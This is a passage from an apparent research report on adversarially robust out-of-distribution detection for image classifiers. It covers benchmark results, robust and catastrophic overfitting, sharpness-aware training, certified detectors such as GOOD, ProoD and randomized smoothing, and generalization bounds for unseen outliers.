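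| Detector | Tiny ImageNet | Places | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 90.1% → 1.4% | 92.3% → 2.0% | 83.8% → 0.0% |
| ALOE | 58.1% → 4.6% | 75.0% → 12.4% | 96.6% → 71.4% |
| ATD | 73.7% → 24.3% | 83.3% → 40.0% | 97.3% → 84.6% |
| RODEO | 72.9% → 37.3% | 93.0% → 66.6% | 99.7% → 96.0% |

Of the four detectors, the vision transformer is the best on unaltered Tiny ImageNet photographs and the worst on attacked ones. RODEO is the most robust on all three outlier sets. Attacks lower its AUROC by only 4 points on digits but by 36 on Tiny ImageNet, to well below chance. Reporting only RODEO's average attacked AUROC over the three sets, 67%, would hide its failure on Tiny ImageNet, the set that resembles the known classes.

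The robust detectors also do worse on near inputs before any attack. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD inputs, the vision transformer reached 94.8% on unaltered images, RODEO 61.5% and ATD 57.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from the transformer's pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. It does show that ATD and RODEO separate these inputs from the known classes only weakly, even without an attack.

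Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested HALO on CIFAR-100, using OOD sets that included CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that robust detection on CIFAR-100 is "still far from solved". HALO's results varied considerably between three training runs that differed only in random seed, so small differences between detectors on this task may be due to chance.

Adversarial training may still help detect unaltered outliers that resemble the known classes if the detection score uses it. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes PRO, which slightly perturbs each input before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, PRO did best among the compared methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for both an ordinary and a robust network, and its results were better with the robust one. Because PRO applies the perturbation itself, these results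 are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who perturbs the input first.

Evidence on attacked near inputs is especially scarce for detectors built on models that connect images with text, such as CLIP. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that work on OOD detection with these models mostly does not cover adversarial inputs. The models' broad training could help them tell a wolf from a dog, but the vision transformer in the table had a similar advantage on unaltered images and lost it completely under attack.

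## Does adversarial outlier training overfit?

Training an ordinary classifier for longer rarely makes it worse on new images, even after it has learned to classify every training image correctly. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that an adversarially trained classifier's robustness on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while its robustness on the training images keeps improving. They called this robust overfitting. A detector could lose robustness in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured whether robust detection declines late in training. There is some evidence that detectors overfit in two other ways, by fitting one set of outliers too closely and by learning to resist only the attack used in training.

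### Robust overfitting in classifiers

Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, by ten after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and again after 150. The network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images shortly after the first cut and 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, its error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only that error would have missed the decline in robustness.

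The same thing happened on other datasets and under the L2 norm. The table gives the lowest error on attacked test images during training, followed by the average error over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% → 45.6% | 25.2% → 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 28.4% → 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 56.8% → 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% → 85.5% | 63.0% → 94.8% |

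The ImageNet figures are noisy and come from fine-tuning networks that other researchers had released. On the smaller datasets, robustness fell by 1 to 8 points after its peak, with larger drops under L-infinity. Changing the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the drop and made the best network less robust. Larger networks were more robust at their peak but also declined afterwards.

One explanation for overfitting is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple statistical models. After a network has learned the general patterns it can find, it can still lower its training loss by memorizing individual images and the attacks on them.

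*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes a more specific mechanism. Some classes share features. Wheels, for example, help a classifier distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but a car's wheels also raise the output for "truck", which the loss penalizes. Early in training, wheels are useful enough to outweigh this penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have, such as their roof shape, but this makes it easier to fool. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200, and the network relied less on shared features at the end of training than at the peak. The later decline was mild at a training budget of 2/255 and worse at larger budgets. These results fit the mechanism, but memorization could also make a network rely less on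 shared features.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured the network's robustness on them during training and kept the version that did best. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, almost the same as the lowest error at any point in training, 46.7%. None of the usual methods for reducing overfitting did better by the end of training. Masking out part of each training image gave an error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and penalizing large weights gave 55.2%.

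Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, and the lowest error fell to 40.2%. The error varied by several points between epochs, so they still needed early stopping. This matters for detectors because outlier training often adds pictures from the same collection, though without class labels.

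Other remedies look for weights at which the loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect it. Some average the weights over many training steps, while others perturb them during training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also reports the same decline when models are trained against shifts in the whole data distribution instead of changes to single images. It attributes the decline mainly to the error that comes from learning a distribution from a finite sample.

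### Does robust detection decline late in training?

The closest evidence comes from RATIO, which trains on adversarially perturbed versions of both known-class images and outliers. Augustin and colleagues report that its robustness peaked at the end of training, while that of a network trained without outliers peaked earlier. They attribute the difference to the additional images, which in effect enlarge the training set.

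The number of images makes this plausible. RATIO was trained on CIFAR-10 for 220 epochs, with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and outliers in each batch. Training therefore used each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images 220 times, along with about 11 million outliers from a collection of 80 million, so most of the outliers were new to the network when they appeared.

But the observation concerns classification, not detection, and Augustin and colleagues don't report a run with fewer outliers, which would test their explanation. During training, they also measured robustness with a seven-step attack that was much weaker than the one in their final tests. A network that slowly became robust only to weak attacks would also seem to improve until the end. The final RATIO network did withstand the stronger attack, so its robustness was real, but it is less certain when that robustness peaked.

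The extra outliers seem to do more than prevent a decline late in training. Augustin and colleagues used early stopping, apparently also for the network trained without outliers, but RATIO was still more accurate than that network on attacked CIFAR-10 images at the same in-distribution budget. Rice and colleagues' extra data also improved the best checkpoint, not just the last one.

Robust detection could peak at a different point in training from robust classification. Known-class images recur in every epoch, so a network can overfit them even if every outlier is new. Such overfitting would lower its confidence on attacked known-class test images, and so lower the AUROC when the attack alters both known-class and OOD images. If the attack altered only OOD images, the AUROC might not fall. ACET doesn't attack known-class images in training, so it has less robustness on them to lose.

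HALO may be at risk of overfitting on the known classes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues built it on TRADES, which trains a network by penalizing differences between its predictions on an image and on the attacked version. Rice and colleagues found that a TRADES classifier's error on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from a low of 45.0% during training to 50.6% at the end. Training on outliers may reduce this overfitting in HALO, as it seems to in RATIO.

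No published learning curve appears to track a detector's adversarial AUROC on unseen outlier types across epochs, so a decline late in training has not been measured. Measuring it would require saving the network at intervals and running the same strong attack on each saved version, using the training outliers, held-out outliers from the same collection, and a dataset of another outlier type. A growing gap between AUROC on the training outliers and on the held-out outliers would indicate memorization. If AUROC declined only on the other outlier type, the detector would be specializing in the kind of image it trained on.

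### How often does the network see each outlier?

The average number of times each outlier is drawn during training roughly indicates when memorization is likely. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 version of ACET for 100 passes through 50,000 images, with one outlier for each known-class image, which makes five million outlier draws. The table divides this number by the size of several outlier collections.

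| Collection | Approximate number of images | Average views per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images, as used for ACET | 50 million | 0.1 |
| Cleaned subset of Tiny Images | 300,000 | 17 |
| Food-101 or Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 training set, for comparison | 50,000 | 100 |

If the draws from the 50 million images are independent, about 90% of the images never appear and fewer than one in 200 appear more than once. Nearly every outlier is therefore new to the network, which has almost no opportunity to memorize them, and its training loss on outliers also measures its performance on new images from the same collection. Even GOOD, which trained for 900 epochs, used each outlier only 0.9 times on average.

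This abundance ended in 2020, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images because it contained offensive pictures and labels. Researchers have since used much smaller collections. Hendrycks and colleagues released a cleaned subset of 300,000 images from Tiny Images. Tests of ATOM and ATD have used Food-101, and *RODEO* describes versions of ALOE and ATD trained with Tiny ImageNet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used TIN-597, another set of natural images, for outlier exposure without attacks. RODEO generates its outliers by steering a diffusion model from known-class images towards related labels, such as "nail" when the known class is "screw".

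With these smaller collections, robustness on outliers could also decline late in training. Seventeen views of each image may be enough, since robustness in one of Rice and colleagues' SVHN experiments began to decline after the ninth epoch, when the network had seen each image only nine times. A decline is more likely with fifty views, but its start can't be predicted from the number of views alone, because it also depends on the learning rate, the budget and the network. Random crops and fresh attacks also make each view of an image slightly different.

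Outliers may be harder to overfit than known-class images in one respect, since they all have the same target and the network has no individual labels to memorize. The exception is an outlier that shows a known class, such as a truck left in the collection, because one training term teaches the network to classify trucks and the other to treat this truck as an outlier. After training on the picture once, the network can only learn an output between the two targets, but after fifty repetitions it can memorize the picture as a special case. Methods that select the hardest outliers, such as ATOM, would repeat these pictures even more often if the collection were small.

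Repetition might also help explain why ALOE did so much worse when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it on food photographs than in its original tests with Tiny Images. The experiments differed in other ways, so they don't isolate this effect. A direct test would be to train the same detector on 300,000 images and on several million from the same source, changing nothing else.

### When new images don't help

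A detector can overfit to one type of outlier even if it never sees the same image twice, and more images of that type would not solve the problem. *RODEO* replaced Tiny ImageNet with Gaussian noise, SVHN or MNIST in the training of ALOE and ATD, keeping everything else the same. Both detectors became markedly worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. Gaussian noise shows the problem most clearly because a computer can generate unlimited new samples. Megyeri's detector had the same problem, rejecting new samples of its synthetic training noise but not photographs.

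*RODEO* also explains the effect of distance with a simple model. Known-class images are points scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers are scattered in the same way around a distant centre. The best robust classifier places its boundary halfway between zero and the centre of the training outliers. Suppose the outliers in the test are centred at 4 and an attacker can move each by 0.5 towards zero. These are the resulting error rates:

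| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Attacked test outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 69% |

The classifier is optimal for its training data in every row. It fails in the last row because excluding distant training outliers does not require a boundary closer to the known classes.

The direction of the training outliers matters as well. In a second version of the model, the points have almost no spread and all training outliers lie on one side of the known classes. A test outlier on the opposite side is always accepted, so the worst-case error is 50% when known-class images and outliers are equally common. If the training outliers surround the known classes, the best boundary is a sphere and the error falls to zero. Real images don't form such simple clusters, but the model shows why variety can matter more than the number of images. For example,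 a million food photographs might prevent memorization but leave most directions uncovered.

### Learning to resist only the training attack

A network can also overfit to the attack used in training. The best-known case involves FGSM, a one-step attack that researchers train with because it needs much less compute than PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes runs in which accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training images, and calls this catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD collapsed around epoch 13 while accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images.

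Suppose a network's loss is 0.1 on an unaltered image, 3.0 after a change of 4/255 and 0.1 again after a change of 8/255. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves in one step to the last point, where the loss is low, while PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak after two steps. Training against FGSM encourages this shape because the network only needs a low loss at the points FGSM reaches. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the result as gradient masking, which the network here learns during training.

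Starting FGSM from a random point helps, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that this doesn't reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting and works mainly by making the perturbations smaller. The paper proposes GradAlign, which encourages gradients to point in the same direction throughout the perturbation ball, so that a single step can still find a strong perturbation. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast training methods still involve a lot of hidden tuning, which researchers often do to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

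Rice and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of overfitting by how to detect them. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, because the network really is robust on its training images. When they shortened the FGSM step to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting still raised the error on attacked test images from 53.7% to 59.8%.

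ACET has a weakness similar to catastrophic overfitting, even though its attack takes 20 to 40 steps. Augustin and colleagues tried several attack schedules and kinds of data augmentation on CIFAR-100 but never obtained a robust ACET network. The attack failed to come near the maximum loss, so the training loss no longer measured the worst-case loss. With 20-step attacks, they saw robustness decline gradually rather than collapse suddenly as it does under FGSM.

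Outlier training may be especially prone to this problem because it encourages flat outputs, which leave PGD no gradient to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET with an attack that started at the outlier itself, so if the output was flat there, the attack could not move, however many steps it ran. ATOM, which trains with only five attack steps, may also have overfitted to its attack, since its CIFAR networks withstood ordinary PGD but not more varied attacks.

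It is less clear what happened to ACET on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a larger network. Augustin and colleagues write that the attack seemed to fail at some point during training. But the network also became unsure about the known classes, so it no longer performed its original task, which is a collapse rather than overfitting. The outlier loss is low in both failures, so to tell them apart a developer would need to check the classification accuracy and run a stronger attack on some training outliers.

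RATIO used the same outlier loss and trained without these problems. It also attacks the known-class images, which may make the network smoother overall and so keep gradients around outliers useful. Training on these attacked images also penalizes a network that becomes unsure about everything, but so does ACET's ordinary classification term, which wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

### What the sharpness-aware defence flattens

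*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* applies one of the remedies for overfitting, a flatter loss, to a detector. It trains on attacked known-class images and uses no outliers, so it doesn't test adversarial outlier training directly. It flattens the loss as a function of the network's weights $\theta$. This is different from making the detection score flat around an image, which can mislead an attack. Leaving aside the curved geometry of the actual method, the sharpness is

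$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ its largest allowed size. Each training step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. Two sets of weights may both have a loss of 0.10, but if a small shift raises one loss to 0.12 and the other to 0.60, this procedure favours the first.

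The detector represents each image as a point on a sphere and as a point in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. It rejects an image if its representation is far from those of the training images. In training, it uses the Jitter attack, which rescales the classifier's outputs and adds random noise to the attack's loss. The ablations use CIFAR-10 and average the results over six OOD test sets and six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks:

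| Training | False positive rate at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 69.1% | 79.5% |
| Flattening only | 73.4% | 80.4% |
| Jitter attack only | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Both | 27.7% | 94.8% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Adding flattening lowers the false positive rate by another 5 points, but flattening alone raises it by 4 points. In a simpler detector that uses only the sphere, flattening helps more, lowering the rate from 57.5% to 47.9% when combined with the Jitter attack. These results are for finished networks, so the benefit could come from better training throughout rather than from preventing a late decline.

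The researchers also replaced Jitter with other training attacks, keeping the flattening. The table shows the AUROC for three of them. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision.

| Training attack | No attack | PGD | FGSM | FAB | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60% | 75% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| FGSM | 52% | 85% | 91% | 51% | 50% |
| FAB | 61% | 91% | 61% | 91% | 52% |
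| Jitter | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 95% |

The researchers conclude that training on some attacks makes a detector robust to a particular attack but not to others, and mention overfitting as a difficulty. The network trained on FAB fits this description, with an AUROC of 91% under FAB and 52% under Jitter. But its AUROC is only 61% on unaltered images, so its training may simply have failed.

The network trained on PGD raises a more serious doubt about the test, because its AUROC rises from 60% without an attack to 95% under FGSM. An attack on the detector should never improve detection, since the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The attacks therefore probably targeted the classifier's prediction instead of the distance the detector uses as its score. If so, the table shows how detection responds to several patterns of perturbation, and even the consistently high results for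 Jitter training don't establish robustness to an attacker who targets the detector.

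## What can be proved about perturbations and outliers not seen in training?

Attacks can prove that a detector fails, but a detector that withstands them may still have a weakness they didn't expose. Two kinds of mathematical guarantee cover untested cases. A certificate covers every change within a ball around one image, while a generalization bound limits the average error on outliers drawn from a new distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues make a similar distinction between their certificates, which hold for single images, and an earlier method that guarantees a detection rate over a whole distribution.

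Certificates are strong for house numbers and weak for CIFAR-10. The bounds for new outliers depend on quantities or assumptions that don't fit real images well, and they explain little of what the experiments found.

### Certificates on unseen datasets

For the chimpanzee photograph from the start of this report, GOOD-80's confidence in any CIFAR-10 class provably stays below 22.7% as long as no colour value changes by more than 0.01. The same calculation gives a valid upper bound for any other image, whether or not training included anything like it, but that bound may be close to 100% and therefore useless. The guaranteed AUROC on an unseen dataset combines a proof about perturbations with a measurement over the images in that dataset, so it has to be measured again for each new dataset.

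The table shows how the guarantee on CIFAR-100 photographs varies with the share of training outliers that GOOD trains on with its worst-case loss. The perturbation budget is 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

| Share of outliers | SVHN detector, guaranteed AUROC | CIFAR-10 detector, guaranteed AUROC | CIFAR-10 detector, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 90.3% |
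| 60% | 67.4% | 34.9% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 42.3% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 49.6% | 81.7% |
| 100% | 97.3% | 54.2% | 70.0% |

The house-number detector loses almost no ordinary performance in exchange for its guarantee, since its AUROC without an attack is at least 99% in every row. On the other unseen datasets in the main comparison, GOOD-100's guaranteed AUROC is between 98.1% and 99.8%. The CIFAR-10 detector loses ordinary performance with each gain in its guarantee, which is barely above chance even in the last row.

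Even a weak guarantee can prove that one detector is more robust than another. On these images, GOOD-80's worst case is at least 42.3%, while outlier exposure's is at most 11.0%, the score it reached under attack. GOOD-80 is therefore provably more robust, although neither result is good.

Certifying detection also reduces accuracy less than certifying classification does. GOOD-80 correctly classifies 90.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this with 71.2% for a network that used interval bounds to certify its classification of known-class images at a slightly smaller perturbation budget.

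Interval bounds give no guarantee for ACET. Meinke and colleagues mention later work that used stronger verification methods to obtain some guarantees for ACET networks, but those guarantees were clearly weaker than GOOD's.

### How ProoD adds a certificate to an ordinary classifier

Interval bounds become looser with every layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy. ProoD, the certified detector of Meinke and colleagues, divides the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that an image is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier estimates the class probabilities $p(k\mid x,\text{in})$ on the assumption that it is. ProoD then combines them:

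$$p(k\mid x) = p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}.$$

If the discriminator is sure that an image is an outlier, the result is close to uniform whatever the classifier predicts. An attacker may push the classifier's confidence to 100%, but no further, so

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(\text{in}\mid z).$$

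Only the discriminator needs a certificate. With ten classes, if no allowed change can raise $p(\text{in}\mid z)$ above 10%, the confidence can't exceed 19%.

Training has two stages. The five-layer discriminator first learns to accept unaltered in-distribution images and to reject outliers according to their interval bound at a budget of 0.01. Because it has a single output, it needs only one bound per image and trains more stably than GOOD, which needs a bound for every pair of classes. The researchers then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output.

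Between the stages, they shift the discriminator's output towards "in-distribution". Its training treats in-distribution images and worst-case outliers as equally common, so it tends to score in-distribution images too low. For CIFAR-10, the shift multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by about 20. This protects ordinary performance but weakens the certificate. For example, a ceiling of 10% on $p(\text{in}\mid z)$ becomes 69%, which raises the limit on confidence from 19% to 72%.

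The next table compares detectors for CIFAR-10, all trained on OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. Each pair gives the AUROC without an attack and the guaranteed AUROC at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

| Detector | Classification accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1%, 0% | 97.3%, 0% | 100.0%, 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 76.7%, 47.1% | 90.8%, 43.4% | 97.4%, 70.6% |
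| Discriminator alone | – | 62.9%, 57.1% | 72.6%, 65.6% | 78.1%, 71.5% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8%, 46.1% | 98.3%, 53.3% | 100.0%, 58.3% |

ProoD performs about as well as outlier exposure on unaltered images and, unlike outlier exposure, provides a guarantee. The guarantee is modest. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it is below chance, at 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 19.7% on house numbers. It is better on Restricted ImageNet, where the known classes are animals, at 57.5% on flowers, 65.7% on cars and 67.4% on aircraft.

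At a fixed threshold, ProoD guarantees almost nothing. When it accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the guaranteed upper bound on its false positive rate is at least 99.9% on all the main test sets. On CIFAR-10, actual attacks reach rates between 98.7% and 100%, so loose bounds don't explain the result. The lenient shift probably contributes, since it lets attacked outliers keep fairly high confidence, while the threshold has to be low enough to accept real CIFAR-10 images that are classified with low confidence. The discriminator alone does slightly better, with a bound of 87.5% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no existing method could give useful bounds on this rate.

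The guarantee also weakens gradually beyond the training budget. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 46.1% to 39.2% at 8/255, about three times that budget. ProoD would need a different way of computing bounds for another norm, but its two-part design could stay the same.

ProoD has one guarantee that requires no outlier data. Unlike the ordinary ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied, it doesn't become overconfident as an input is scaled up without limit. In ProoD's discriminator, the units of the last hidden layer can't go below zero, and all their weights into the output are negative. Once the scaling factor is large enough, each unit either stays constant or grows as the factor increases. If at least one grows, the output falls without limit, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ approaches zero and the confidence approaches $1/K$. For real images, the benefit is more theoretical than practical.

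### Randomized smoothing and the cost of changing the norm

Interval bounds require access to every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a standard certificate in 2019, treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each and takes a majority vote. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the same decision, that decision can't change within an L2 distance of

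$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that an attack of L2 length $r$ only shifts the centre of the noise. Whatever the network looks like, this shift can lower the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ at worst, which reaches one half when $r=R$.

The radius is specific to each image, and a user can compute it for every incoming one. With $\sigma=0.1$, a vote of 84% certifies a radius of 0.10 and a vote of 99.9% a radius of 0.31. If the detector accepts an image with a radius of 0.31, and an attacker changed that image by at most 0.31, the detector would also have accepted the original. In practice the user estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

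An L2 certificate gives little protection in the L-infinity norm, because small changes to every colour value add up to a large L2 distance. The table shows the L2 radius needed to cover an L-infinity ball, and the noise needed to certify that radius when 99.9% of the noisy copies agree. The larger images are 224 by 224 pixels.

| L-infinity budget | CIFAR-10: L2 radius | CIFAR-10: noise | Larger images: L2 radius | Larger images: noise |
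|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 12.2 | 3.9 |

Colour values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.56 hides most of a small photograph, and noise of 3.9 leaves nothing recognizable.

Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered the same problem with CCU (certified certain uncertainty), an earlier method with its own certificates. CCU measures distance with a metric that magnifies directions in which the training images vary little. To cover an L-infinity ball, its region must grow by a factor of the square root of the number of colour values, and then again by this magnification. Even for uniform noise, the resulting limit on confidence exceeded the network's confidence on every in-distribution test image, so the guaranteed AUROC was zero. They stress that this reflects a mismatch between threat models and that CCU's certificates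 are meaningful in their own metric.

ROSS, the smoothing-based detector that Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the median score of 25 noisy copies of an input. Medians can be certified because, after an attack of L2 length $r$, the true median can't exceed the score that was originally at percentile $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. But 25 copies are too few to estimate extreme percentiles, so the highest of the 25 scores is an upper bound on the attacked median, with 95% confidence, only for attacks of L2 length up to 0.12. The largest L-infinity ball inside that region has a radius of about 0.6/255, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

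ROSS also adds a bonus for stable scores. This bonus can be large when the noisy scores barely differ, so a certificate for the median doesn't cover the complete score. But the bonus applies only above a threshold that 95% of in-distribution medians exceed, and it never moves a score across that threshold. A certificate for the median would therefore still cover whether ROSS accepts an image at that threshold.

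The published evidence for ROSS consists of attacks, not certificates. At 8/255, an attack that raised the scores of OOD inputs left one existing CIFAR-10 detector, fDBD, with an AUROC of 17.9%, and ROSS raised this to 58.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it raised fDBD's AUROC from 11.0% to 44.7%. Another version of ROSS, based on a score called GEN, shows how the result depends on the noise:

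| Noise | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

At a noise level of 0.25, the detector is close to useless on unaltered images, and a certificate at 8/255 would need more than twice that much noise. ROSS works with networks that were never trained on noisy images, and training on such images would probably help. Meinke and colleagues mention earlier work that used randomized smoothing to certify OOD detection in the L2 norm, but those detectors performed much worse than the best ones even without an attack.

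### A bound for new outliers

A certificate starts from an image that someone already has. To say something about outliers that nobody has collected, a theorem has to relate them to the training outliers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proved such a result to support ALOE. Let $U$ be the distribution of training outliers and $Q$ that of new ones. Let $R_U(G)$ be the error of a detector $G$ under attack, averaged equally over in-distribution images and outliers from $U$, and define $R_Q(G)$ in the same way for $Q$. Then for every detector $G$ in a class $\mathcal{G}$, such as all networks of a given design,

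$$R_Q(G) \;\le\; \inf_{G^*\in\mathcal{G}} R_Q(G^*) \;+\; R_U(G) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d(Q,U).$$

The first term is the lowest error that any detector in the class could achieve on the new outliers, and the second is the error on the training distributions. The third is a divergence between the two kinds of outlier:

$$d(Q,U) = \sup_{G,G'\in\mathcal{G}} \big[e_Q(G)-e_Q(G')\big] - \big[e_U(G)-e_U(G')\big],$$

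where $e_Q(G)$ is the share of outliers from $Q$ that $G$ accepts under attack. A small divergence means that detectors rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of outlier, so one that does well in training will also do well later.

The proof compares $G$ with the best detector $G^*$. Both face the same in-distribution images, so replacing $U$ with $Q$ can widen the gap between their errors by at most half the divergence. The training error of $G^*$ is subtracted on the right-hand side of the resulting inequality, so dropping it gives the bound. If the best possible error is 1%, the training error 4% and the divergence 0.1, the error on new outliers is at most 10%. With a divergence of 1, the limit is 55%, which is worse than guessing.

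Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea in a plane. The known class fills a disk of radius 1 around the origin, and the training outliers fill another disk whose centre is 3 away from the origin. Each candidate detector's boundary is a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, and the training outliers rule out every $r$ of 1.9 or more. The remaining detectors therefore also detect outliers at the same distance in any other direction. This works because every candidate boundary is a circle centred on the origin, whereas the boundary in RODEO's model could stay open on the side without training outliers.

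The divergence is hard to measure for real networks. Measuring it requires searching over every pair of detectors in the class and computing worst-case errors for each pair. Attacks can only underestimate these errors, so the difference between two estimates can be too high or too low. Measuring the divergence also requires samples from $Q$, and anyone who has those can test the detector on them directly.

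A lower limit on the divergence is easier to find, and it can be large. Suppose a detector is trained with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers and tested on house numbers as new outliers, with neither among its known classes. Let $G$ be the GOOD-100 detector for house numbers, and let $G'$ reject everything, so that it makes no errors on either kind of outlier. $G$ wrongly accepts most house numbers but provably rejects most attacked photographs. If its guaranteed AUROC is $A$, then at some threshold its acceptance rates on the two differ by at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$. For a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3%, this is 0.77. The divergence is therefore at least 0.77 for any class that contains both detectors, and the bound can't guarantee an error below 38%.

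The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. ACET for CIFAR-10, trained with photographs as outliers, had nearly the same adversarial AUROC on house numbers as on held-out photographs from the same collection. The bound doesn't predict this because it must hold for every network in the class, including a house-number detector that training on CIFAR-10 would never produce.

It is more useful for sorting failures. Megyeri's noise-trained detector had a small training error, so its failure on photographs must come from the other two terms. The first term is probably large for pickup trucks and a CIFAR-10 detector. ATOM's failure was in the second term, since a retrained version did badly even on held-out images from its own outlier collection. A weak attack can hide such a failure, which a certificate prevents by putting a proven upper limit on the training error.

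The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make the same set of changes in both settings, so it covers a new kind of outlier but not a larger budget or a different norm.

### ATOM's Proposition 1

In their theory for ATOM, Chen and colleagues avoid the divergence by assuming that in-distribution data follow a Gaussian distribution, that the detector accepts everything inside a sphere, and that OOD inputs lie mostly outside a ball around the same centre (Proposition 1).

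These assumptions are powerful, as the case of a detector that already knows the centre shows. Let each of $d$ colour values vary independently around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. In-distribution images then lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre, and a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma$ wrongly rejects at most a share $e^{-\gamma^2/2}$ of them. An L-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon$ can move an image by at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in the L2 norm. An OOD input that starts farther from the centre than

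$$\sigma\sqrt d + \sigma\gamma + \epsilon\sqrt d$$

therefore stays outside the sphere whatever the attacker does. If 2% of OOD inputs start closer than this, the detector accepts at most 2% under attack. The new outliers don't have to resemble the training outliers in any way. A real detector has to learn the sphere from data, and outliers close to the boundary help it do so more than distant ones, which is the argument for ATOM's selection of hard outliers.

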